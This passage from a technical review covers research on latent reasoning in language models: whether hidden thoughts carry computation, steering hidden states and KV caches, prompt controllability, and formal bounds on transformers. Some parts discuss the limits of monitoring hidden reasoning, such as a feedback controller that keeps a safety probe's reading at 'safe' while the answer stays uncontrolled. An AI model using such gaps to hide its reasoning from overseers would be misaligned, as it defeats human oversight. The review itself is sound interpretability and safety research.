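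To check this on many problems, the researchers searched each thought's ten highest-ranked tokens for a complete correct solution, with every number appearing before the result that depended on it. The search could also use numbers from the question. It found a solution for 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model, and for 24 to 36% of incorrectly answered ones. Chance doesn't explain the result, because solutions from unrelated problems turned up in only 2 to 8% of cases, even when the researchers tried five and counted the best. For three of the four models, however, the rate fell to between 8 and 17% when the search couldn't use numbers from the question, because those models mostly stored results and not the numbers used to calculate them.

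Another method doesn't need the correct solution in advance. It starts from a guess about which calculation a thought represents, changes one of the numbers in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes accordingly. For GPT-2 with Coconut, this confirmed a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such checks per step had to succeed, and in 67% when all three had to. The thoughts therefore follow the calculation, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that neither method proves that the model uses these steps to reach its answer.

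### When the thoughts carry the calculation

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, supply such causal evidence for a much simpler task. They trained a three-layer transformer with CODI to update a number repeatedly:

$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}\,x_t+1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, or 16 modulo 50. The logit lens showed the intermediate result in all six thoughts.

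The researchers then changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and restored individual hidden states from the original run. Restoring the state at the marker before the thoughts recovered the correct answer in every case. Restoring the first thought worked in about 80% of cases and the second in about 70%, but restoring the later ones had no effect. When they blocked the answer position from attending to the thoughts and their markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The last input, 5, instead went directly to the answer position.

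In this model, the thoughts contained the intermediate result and the answer depended on them. With three updates, both intermediate results appeared in the thoughts. With four or more, only the last one or two appeared, even in problems with 31 updates. Increasing the number of thoughts to as many as 20 didn't help. Capacity can't be the obstacle, since a number modulo 50 takes less than six bits and all 30 intermediate results would fit into about 170 bits.

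Liang and Pan attribute this to how much the answer depends on earlier inputs. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so the model needs only the previous number's remainder after division by 5. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them discards information. The answer therefore usually depends on the last few inputs and a rough summary of the rest. With a prime modulus such as 41, no step discards information, so every input matters. Accuracy dropped sharply in that case, and the intermediate results disappeared from the thoughts. They found the same pattern in a non-arithmetic task where they could directly control how many steps discarded information.

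Much of the disagreement between the three studies comes from their different tasks. Zhang and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe agree that models trained on logic puzzles can answer largely without using their thoughts. On arithmetic, the thoughts contain recognisable steps, and in Liang and Pan's small model some of these steps determine the answer. The studies still disagree about how far these findings extend. Zhang and colleagues treat the thoughts as empty in general, which the arithmetic results contradict. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current latent models mostly follow interpretable steps. Liang and Pan's results on longer problems cast doubt on this, because the last step can be readable even when the earlier ones are missing.

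### Training the thoughts on written steps

CODI tries to make latent reasoning more predictable by having one model learn in two roles. As a teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer. As a student, it produces a fixed number of thoughts and then the answer. An additional term in the training signal brings the student's hidden states $h$ close to the teacher's at the token just before the answer. Leaving out the weights of the terms, the quantity to minimise is

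$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}+\lVert h_{\text{student}}-h_{\text{teacher}}\rVert_1$$

The last term adjusts only the student. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication with Llama 3.2 1B, CODI scored 56.0% on GSM8k-Aug, close to the 59.4% scored with written steps. Coconut scored 35.7%, below the 45.3% that CODI's developers had reported for it.

CODI controls where the reasoning ends up but not the thoughts that lead there, so two training runs could satisfy the same condition with different ones. In Liang and Pan's experiments, removing the last term didn't change how the model used its thoughts. This pattern of use disappeared only when they also removed the teacher's training on written steps, which suggests that learning to write the steps mattered most.

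*CoLT* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, supervises every step. It divides a written solution into equal pieces and trains each thought to encode one piece. A monitor could then check each thought for the step it should contain. But this training doesn't ensure that the answer depends on what the thoughts contain, so swapping and patching tests would still be necessary.

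### Refining the hidden states before the answer

Hsu and Yao (2026), in *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, add a correction stage between reading the question and writing the answer. Their method, ReLAR, condenses the final hidden states into a summary of 256 numbers. One small network uses the summary to choose how many corrections to make, up to three, and another chooses the direction $v_t$ and size $\alpha_t$ of each one:

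$$h_{t+1}=h_t+\alpha_t v_t$$

After each correction, the method updates the summary. The model finally answers from a blend of the original hidden states and the last summary. Training rewards a correction if it makes the right answer more probable, and subtracts a small penalty for the extra step.

The table shows accuracy with Gemma 2B. PubMedQA contains medical questions to be answered yes, no or maybe, and GSM-Hard is a harder version of GSM8K.

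| Version | PubMedQA | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.1% | 48.5% | 29.1% | 34.8% |
| Fixed number of corrections | 73.0% | 63.8% | 36.5% | 52.8% |
| Adaptive number | 76.7% | 66.7% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Adaptive number and direction | 77.7% | 68.5% | 41.1% | 57.5% |

Most of the gain came from having a correction stage at all. Choosing the direction added less than two points. It slightly lowered the result on GSM-Hard but improved the balance between the three answer types on PubMedQA. A PubMedQA question took 0.14 seconds, versus 9.09 seconds with written reasoning.

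Hsu and Yao use the word "reliable" in their title, but they measure stability by whether the right answer becomes more probable from one correction to the next, which doesn't show whether repeated runs agree. They say their results are averages over three random seeds, but their technical details give a single fixed seed, 42. ReLAR's two small networks also produce probability distributions over the number and type of corrections, so to repeat a run, the software must either always take the most probable choice or save the seed.

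### Adding noise to get several paths

A deterministic latent model produces the same thoughts every time, so repeating a question can't reveal alternative lines of reasoning. Some researchers therefore add random noise to the hidden states:

$$\tilde h_k=h_k+\sigma\,\eta_k$$

Here $\eta_k$ is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Recording the seed makes this noise repeatable, as it does for sampled tokens. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) starts several paths from one hidden state with different noise and compares their answers. The system treats the answer as more reliable if the paths agree and can decline to answer if they don't, so it answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right.

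The strength of the noise is difficult to set. *GTS* (2026) reports that the model explores too little when the noise is weak, and that strong noise scatters the paths too widely. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small additional network to choose the distribution of the noise at each step. *Latent Thought Flow* (2026) makes randomness part of the model itself by drawing each thought from a normal distribution, and it lets the number of thoughts vary, including none. It also warns that exploring such a large space without guidance is unstable and tends to produce meaningless states.

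Agreement between noisy paths is useful evidence only if the answer depends on the thoughts. If a model has learned to solve logic puzzles without them, as the models in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test had, ten noisy paths could give the same answer whether it is right or wrong, because the noise changes only thoughts that the answer doesn't use. Cutting the thoughts short on a sample of questions before relying on the agreement would show whether the answers depend on them.

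## Steering hidden reasoning from outside

Users can try to control a model's reasoning through the prompt. Whoever runs the model can also change its hidden states or KV cache. For any such intervention, it is useful to know which results it can produce from a given starting point, and what share of starting points allow it to produce a chosen result.

### What a short prompt can bring about

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took these questions from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and thermostats. Their starting point is a text $x_0$ that the user can't change, and the intervention is a prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output $y$ that some such prompt produces under greedy decoding:

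$$R_k(x_0)=\{\,y:\ \text{some } u \text{ with } |u|\le k \text{ makes the model continue } u+x_0 \text{ with } y\,\}$$

If $x_0$ is the Dallas prompt, "Sacramento" is reachable with $k=10$ if any ten tokens or fewer make it the most probable next word. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection of texts and targets if the target is out of reach in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases:

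$$\Pr\big[\,y\notin R_k(x_0)\,\big]\le\epsilon$$

Researchers searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B or Llama-7B output one chosen token. On 5,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, they could make the models output the token that actually came next at least 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7B, and prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

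These figures are lower bounds because a search can miss a prompt that works. Each text could also have its own prompt, so a string that produces "Sacramento" after one snippet may not do so after another.

Only a proof can show that an output is out of reach, and Bhargava and colleagues have one for a single attention layer. Take the layer's output at one position when only $x_0$ is present, and let $Y_\perp$ be the part of it at right angles to the target. The target is unreachable if

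$$\lVert Y_\perp\rVert>k\,\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ limits how much one added token can contribute and depends on the size of the layer's matrices and input vectors. The proof leaves out the feedforward parts, the residual connections and the stacking of layers, so it can't rule out any output of a complete model.

### How many runs it takes to estimate control

A search for the best possible prompt doesn't show what ordinary requests achieve. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate this by sampling. They choose a distribution of permitted inputs, a distribution of starting texts and a measurement, such as the formality of the output on a scale from 0 to 1, which they divide into a finite number of ranges. For each range $y$, let $\mu(y)$ be the share of starting texts from which random inputs lead to $y$ with a probability of at least $p$. The $\alpha$-controllable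 set contains the ranges that are reachable from nearly everywhere:

$$C_\alpha=\{\,y:\ \mu(y)\ge 1-\alpha\,\}$$

In one of the paper's examples, each of the sentence lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 is reachable from three of the four starting texts. With $\alpha=0.25$, the controllable set is those four lengths.

To estimate the set, the algorithm draws $n$ starting texts, tries $m$ random inputs on each, and keeps the results that turn up for every text. The sample sizes must satisfy

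$$m\ge\max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta_R/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right),\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of ranges, and $\delta_R$ is the accepted risk of missing a reachable range for one text. The tolerated error from ranges that don't belong in the final set is $\epsilon$, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With $N=10$, $p=0.05$, $\delta_R=0.001$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=\delta_C=0.05$, the algorithm needs 180 inputs for each of 57 texts, or 10,260 runs. The overall confidence is $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^n$, about 90% in this example.

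The bounds require independent samples and a bounded measurement, but no assumptions about how the model works. They hold only for the chosen inputs, starting texts and measurement, so a different style of prompt needs a new estimate. Results with a probability below $p$ don't count as reachable, which would normally exclude the rare strings that Bhargava and colleagues searched for.

Cheng and colleagues also claim that the estimate never leaves out a controllable result, but their own example contradicts this. If each of the four sentence lengths fails for a different starting text, no length occurs for all four texts, and the estimate is empty. The method protects against overstating control, but a result missing from the estimate may still be reachable from most starting texts.

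In the main test, three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters had to write stories with a given formality and received feedback over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable at $\alpha=0.1$. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B was not. The models often overcorrected, even though the feedback included the requested score and the score of the last story.

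A model counts as fully controllable if every level of formality has a request that produces it, so a model that wrote formal text when asked for informal text, and the reverse, would qualify. The team therefore also measured how far the output was from the request. The median error for Qwen3-4B with examples was 0.09. For the larger Qwen 14B, with one turn and no examples, the error was about 0.25, not much better than the 0.33 expected from choosing at random.

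### Telling a model how to reason

Prompts can also include instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions, each with one instruction about the form of the chain of thought. The model was told to reason in a particular language, stay within a word limit, end with a fixed sentence, use JSON (a structured data format), write only in capital letters or avoid commas. A program checked whether the model complied.

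On average, the models followed the instruction in 15.6% of their chains of thought, compared with 57.3% when it applied to reasoning written in their visible answers. The best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 25.0% and 78.7%. No model ever wrote its chain of thought in JSON or in capitals.

Language seemed to be the easiest instruction to follow, though 14 of the 52 language instructions (27%) asked for English, which the models would probably have used anyway. DeepSeek-R1 followed the language instruction every time, and the other models all scored above 27%. The paper describes the word limit inconsistently. In the main text, each model has its own limit, set so that the model would meet it 20% of the time without being told to. According to the appendix, the benchmark applies GPT-OSS-120B's limit to every model, and GPT-OSS-120B usually writes the shortest chains. If so, the other models could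 score below 20% without being any less responsive to the instruction.

Compliance was lower on harder sets of questions. The average correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance was 0.78, though each correlation was calculated from only five sets. Telling a model it had failed and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but part of this gain came from shorter second attempts that met the word limit.

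Training helped more, but it made the model less accurate. Kwon and colleagues rewrote GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought to follow the instructions, then fine-tuned the model on 238 of the rewritten versions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715 examples, compliance was 44% and accuracy was 68%.

The study left out closed models because their providers don't release the full chain of thought. Newer models may do better, but later work still reports similar problems. *Thinking Inertia* describes models that keep thinking when told not to. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that when a model's thinking mode is on, a good average score can hide worse compliance with particular constraints. That paper concerns instructions about the answer rather than the reasoning. So does *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), which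 found that longer chains of thought and training for reasoning often made models worse at following users' constraints.

Even perfect compliance would control only the written steps, not the hidden computation behind them.

### Adding a direction to the hidden states

Activation steering changes the hidden states directly. In a common version, contrastive activation addition, researchers collect prompts $x_i$ with one answer that shows a behaviour, $y_i^+$, and one that doesn't, $y_i^-$. For honesty, the prompt could be "Is the sky often blue?" with the answers "Yes" and "No". They record the hidden state $a$ at the answer token in one layer and average the differences to get a steering vector $v$. While the model runs, they add a multiple of it to the hidden state $h$ in the same layer:

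$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)\big],\qquad h'=h+\lambda v$$

Researchers must choose the strength $\lambda$ and the layer. They usually try several combinations and keep the one that works best, because a weak push does little and a strong one damages the text.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the method on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B Chat, with 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. They computed each vector from 250 examples, added it in layer 13 with $\lambda=1$, and measured how far the logit of the desired answer moved relative to that of the other answer on 500 new questions. The average effect was positive, but steering made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending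 on the behaviour. These cases include small shifts that left the chosen answer unchanged.

Steering worked best where the individual differences $a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)$ pointed in similar directions. If half of them are $(2,0)$ and half $(0,2)$, the average is $(1,1)$, which is at 45 degrees to every example. Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of prompting the model while recording the hidden states. The resulting vectors for one behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which is almost at right angles, yet they worked about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a thesis on the same model and datasets, suggests this is because many behaviours don't correspond to a single straight direction.

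### Side effects and new kinds of input

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including ordinary prompts and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods targeted up to 500 concepts, and another language model scored how clearly each response expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers also measured fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests.

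Any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects overall. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the 9-billion-parameter model's concept score by 1.30 but lowered the other measures by 0.12 on a normalised scale. As the team increased the strength of the interventions, concept scores and side effects generally rose together. Methods that learned their intervention by training tended to balance the two better than those that averaged differences. The team applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, and another layer might suit some of them better.

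Earlier studies reviewed in Braun's thesis found that steering vectors often failed when the prompt differed from those used to compute them. On Gemma, the target concept often still appeared when vectors from English examples were applied to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but the responses became less fluent and less relevant to the request.

It is hard to predict which other behaviours a steering vector will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Similarity between the vectors explained at most 23% of these interactions. The paper reports that a different method can rank the side effects before anyone applies the vector.

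A change in behaviour also doesn't show that the vector's meaning caused it, since adding any large vector may disturb the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore compares each vector with controls, including one of the same length and one computed after shuffling the labels of the examples. If the shuffled vector works as well, the effect depends little on the intended concept.

### One edit to the cache

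Activation steering normally adds its vector again for every new token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, instead make a single change to the KV cache after the model has read the prompt. To get small models to reason step by step, they prepare pairs of prompts that contain worked examples. One prompt in each pair shows the reasoning, and the other shows only the answers. They average the differences in the keys and values at the last token to get two vectors per layer, $S_K$ and $S_V$, and add them to the cached entries of one token in the new prompt:

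$$K'=K+c_K S_K,\qquad V'=V+c_V S_V$$

Changing a token's value adds $w\,c_V S_V$ to the attention output of any later token that gives the edited token a weight of $w$. Changing its key multiplies that weight, before normalisation, by $\exp(c_K\,q\cdot S_K/\sqrt{d})$, where $q$ is the later token's query and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. If the edited token had a weight of 5% and this factor is 2, its weight rises to 9.5%, and all the other weights shrink slightly.

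The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the study's six models, which have between 360 million and 8 billion parameters. ARC-c consists of science questions, CSQA of common-sense questions, and PIQA of questions about everyday physical tasks.

| Method | ARC-c | GSM8K | CSQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no steering | 59.9 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| Greedy, prompt ends with "Let's think step by step" | 61.1 | 50.9 | 56.3 | 68.2 |
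| Greedy, activation steering | 60.6 | 49.6 | 55.2 | 66.3 |
| Greedy, cache steering | 62.6 | 49.1 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| Sampling, no steering | 59.2 | 48.4 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Sampling, cache steering | 60.6 | 48.0 | 54.4 | 67.0 |

With greedy decoding, cache steering improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but on average it did no better than adding one sentence to the prompt. On GSM8K the improvement was negligible, and five of the six models got slightly worse with sampling. Llama 3.1 70B gained more on harder questions, going from 66.2% to 73.6% on part of the MATH benchmark and from 40.4% to 44.9% on GPQA-Diamond. The added sentence matched cache steering on GPQA-Diamond but lowered the MATH score to 62.7%.

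Belitsky and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of coefficients. They tested this with Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-c, where the unsteered model scored 53.7%. Accuracy peaked at 56.4% with a $c_K$ of 0.3 and at 55.0% with a $c_V$ of about 6, but fell below 52% when $c_V$ exceeded 8. Generation didn't break down the way it can when activation steering is too strong, but a poor choice of $c_V$ could lower accuracy by more than the best choice raised it. They tuned the coefficients separately for each model and benchmark.

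Cache steering affected the form of the reasoning more than its accuracy. The average response of Llama 3.2 1B grew from 122 to 291 tokens. In another test, the team computed vectors for five styles of reasoning and applied them to a model with 360 million parameters on 20 questions. The responses had the intended structure in 95% of cases for numbered steps and for "if, then" chains, 90% for analogies, 35% for stating a strategy before carrying it out, and 15% for labeling each premise and inference.

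On one GPU, decoding took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without cache steering, compared with about 15 for activation steering. Cache steering makes a single edit, and the edited entry stays fixed. The edit's effect can still grow, because every later token can attend to that entry, and the altered hidden states that result go into the cache as new keys and values. Belitsky and colleagues argue that the single edit eliminates the build-up of errors from repeated edits, which is true of the edited entry but not necessarily of later ones.

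Studies disagree about whether to change keys or values. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), adding vectors to both at full strength reduced the share of coherent text to 27%. Changing only the values worked, and the whole effect came from the middle third of the layers. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) got better results from keys, but it scaled existing keys instead of adding a vector to them. Scaling a key strengthens or weakens its existing matches with queries, whereas adding a vector can make it match unrelated queries. Keys are also rotated according to their position, so a vector from one position may not fit another. The small value of $c_K$ that worked best for Belitsky and colleagues suggests that added vectors disturb keys more easily than values.

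### Why steering shifts averages

The effect of a small push depends on how the later layers respond to it. Let $m$ be the logit of the desired answer minus that of the alternative. For an input $x$,

$$m(h+\lambda v)-m(h)\approx\lambda\,g_x\cdot v$$

where the gradient $g_x$ describes how much $m$ changes with each entry of the hidden state. The steering vector is the same for every input, but the gradient is not. Suppose $g_x\cdot v$ is 2, 1 and −0.5 for three questions. At $\lambda=1$, the average shift is 0.83 in the desired direction, although one question moves the wrong way. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles all three shifts, so that question moves twice as far in the wrong direction.

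This approximation fails for strong pushes, but it helps interpret the results from Llama 2. If the shifts followed a normal distribution with a third of them below zero, their mean would be only 0.43 standard deviations above zero. An operator could rely on the vector to change a rate over thousands of questions, but would know little about how it would affect the next question.

Later layers can also weaken the effect of steering. Islam and colleagues found that perturbing Llama's input in some directions had almost no effect on the final hidden state, and Jaca and colleagues found that small errors shrank in the last layers of their model. Both studies perturbed the input rather than adding steering vectors, so they are only indirect evidence that later layers counteract steering. Normalisation also limits the effect of large steering vectors.

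A concept can also influence the answer through several representations. For example, a vector that changes only the Texas features doesn't remove the direct route from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found. The context determines which representation matters. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude, the model named the wrong language but kept writing fluent Spanish.

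For the same reason, success doesn't prove that steering produced the intended internal state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests this with a task in which the model tracks a state with a visible part and a hidden bit. If only the hidden bit changes, the rules of the task determine the correct continuation, so researchers can check whether a vector recreates the activation that the model normally uses or gets the same behaviour in another way.

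*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces a hidden state that no prompt can produce. The proof assumes exact numbers, but the paper's experiments gave similar results for a model with 4-bit weights. A harmful response under steering is therefore weak evidence that a user could get the same response with a prompt, and a good response doesn't show how the model behaves without steering.

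One practical remedy is to check whether steering is working and adjust it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares hidden states with and without steering during the first few tokens and predicts whether the attempt will succeed. On new concepts, the predictor had a macro-F1 score of about 0.7 out of 1. This score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the possible outcomes. An operator could use the predictor to stop many failing attempts early, but would also miss some and stop others that would have worked.

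*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) corrects the hidden states as the model runs, using the kind of controller that keeps an oven at a set temperature. It also describes an earlier method that uses a linear approximation and, at each decoding step, moves the hidden states into a region marked as safe. Feedback can correct for differences between inputs, which a fixed vector can't. But the controller regulates only what it measures. If the model computes its answer from a representation that the probe doesn't measure, the controller will keep the probe's reading at "safe" without controlling the answer.

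## What can be proved or bounded about the hidden computation

Steering experiments show how a model behaves on the prompts that researchers tried. A proof can also cover prompts that nobody has tried, but it needs a precise property, a defined set of inputs and a bound that holds through every layer. "The model reasons correctly about geography" is too vague to prove. A precise property can be about the output, such as "the logit of 'Austin' stays above every other logit", or about the hidden computation, such as "this attention head gives its largest weight to 'Dallas'".

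Work on transformers mostly considers small changes to the input vectors. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from a sentence $x$ that the model assigns to class $c$. They allow the vectors of chosen words to move by at most $\epsilon$, and the property holds if every resulting input $x'$ satisfies

$$\min_{i\ne c}\big(z_c(x')-z_i(x')\big)>0$$

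where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$. A verifier computes a lower bound on the left-hand side. If the bound is positive, the classification is safe for the whole set, which contains infinitely many points. If it is negative, either the model can fail or the bound is too loose, and the verifier can't tell which.

### Why attention has no fixed limit on its sensitivity

The simplest kind of bound is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that

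$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$. If $L$ is 10 and the input moves by 0.1, the output moves by at most 1, which cannot overturn a lead of 3 between two logits.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Suppose each hidden state is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and three tokens have the hidden states $a$, $-a$ and $x$. When $x$ is near zero, the attention output at the third token changes $(2a^2+1)/3$ times as fast as $x$. This ratio is 67 for $a=10$ and 6,667 for $a=100$, so no single Lipschitz constant works for every $a$.

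*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite, so the vectors representing real tokens can't be arbitrarily large. For token vectors up to a given size, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the Lipschitz constant of attention grows at most with the square root of the number of tokens $n$. In BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, it grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ on ordinary text and as $n^{1/2}$ on inputs designed to be difficult. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the constant by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 on the difficult inputs.

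Depth causes a bigger problem. The usual bound for a stack of layers is the product of their constants, so 32 layers with a constant of 2 each give 4.3 billion. For one prompt on the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, Islam and colleagues calculated that an error in the most sensitive direction grows by a factor of only 615, equivalent to 1.22 per layer. The product is far too high because errors grow that much only if each layer passes on the error in exactly the direction that the next layer amplifies most.

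### Following a set of inputs through the layers

Verifiers get tighter bounds by tracking the range of values that each operation can produce. To keep this manageable, they replace curved functions with linear upper and lower limits. For example, if a query entry $q$ and a key entry $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, their product is at most $q-k+1$. This limit is exact at three of the four corners of that range but too high by 4 at the fourth, $q=1$, $k=-1$. Another valid upper limit, $k-q+1$, is exact at that corner but too high by 4 at $q=-1$, $k=1$. An earlier method used the same limit for every product, whereas Liu and colleagues search for the best mixture of the two for each product.

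Liu and colleagues tested this on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on the four-layer TinyBERT, changing one word's vector at a time. The search made little difference with one layer, but with six it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could, presumably because small improvements add up over the layers. However, the average time per task on one dataset rose from 11 to 974 seconds. They acknowledge that a small region around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words, so certifying that region may reveal little about the effect of replacing one word with another.

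*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) explains why finding the exact worst case is hard even for one attention head. The main obstacle is multiplying two quantities that both vary, not the softmax. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within simple sets, an algorithm can find the worst case efficiently. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

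Ataei also shows that bounding one operation at a time makes a verifier's bounds looser. Suppose one part of the network outputs $x$ and another outputs $-x$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Their sum is always zero, but bounding each output separately allows the sum to reach 2. Bounding the attention weights and values together avoids much of this looseness. Ataei's bound applies to one attention head at a time. On every head of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), it was tighter than the bounds from standard linear methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

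*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when all the input vectors change slightly. The table compares the share of cases the paper's method certified with the share in which a search found no counterexample. The second share is an upper limit on what any method could certify.

| Model and layer | Largest change per entry | Certified | No counterexample found | Time per input |
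|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 seconds |

The gap widens with model size and depth, although the largest model had the smallest changes. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so these certificates don't cover replacing even one word.

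For GPT-2's next token, the method certified 45 of 50 cases when comparing only the top 20 candidates, but 20 of 50 when comparing the whole vocabulary. Results beyond the first layer depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A sampled estimate can miss the worst case, so these results are better described as well-tested estimates than as proofs, although Zhang and colleagues call all their certified results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests.

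The method can still reveal differences in mechanism. Earlier research had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer as detectors of repeated words. For changes of up to 0.0005, the method certified one head's choice of token as stable on all 60 prompts and the other's on only one. The heads also differed on the unchanged prompts, where the first attended to the expected word on all 60 and the second on only 36, so the paper overstates when it describes the difference as invisible when researchers inspect single inputs.

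*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the hidden state when synonyms replace words in a sentence. It examines one layer at a time, and its verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. The verified bounds for GPT-2 were looser in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier is not the only cause. Retraining one layer's autoencoder with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest.

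A better verifier might not raise that number. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and no verifier can prove that the prediction is stable in those cases.

### Proofs based on how the model works

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas the certificates above cover small regions around chosen inputs. It uses an explanation of how the model works to shorten the proof.

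"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test all of them. The models worked by attending much more to larger numbers and copying the number they attended to. A number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1.

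Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a number from the model's weights, and a theorem shows that, for any model with this architecture, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the amount of calculation the program does.

| Method | Operations, approximately | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
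| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from deviations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method works because attention outputs a weighted average, so a model that is right on certain simpler inputs must also be right on the inputs that combine them. The third method also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number, and assumes the worst case for the rest. The models are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs establish less of that accuracy. The last two rows show that using the model's structure better can improve the bound without lengthening the proof.

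These proofs have an advantage over ordinary circuit analysis, where results can vary with the choice of prompts. A mistaken explanation weakens the bound but can't make it false, because the theorem holds for any weights. Gross and colleagues also found tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely, although the clearest such relationship was moderate ($R^2 = 0.41$).

The main obstacle is the small part of the computation that the explanation leaves out. In these models, a product of four matrices determines the attention scores, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of that product. Replacing the product with the pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately saves work, but the proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so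 the proof guarantees almost nothing.

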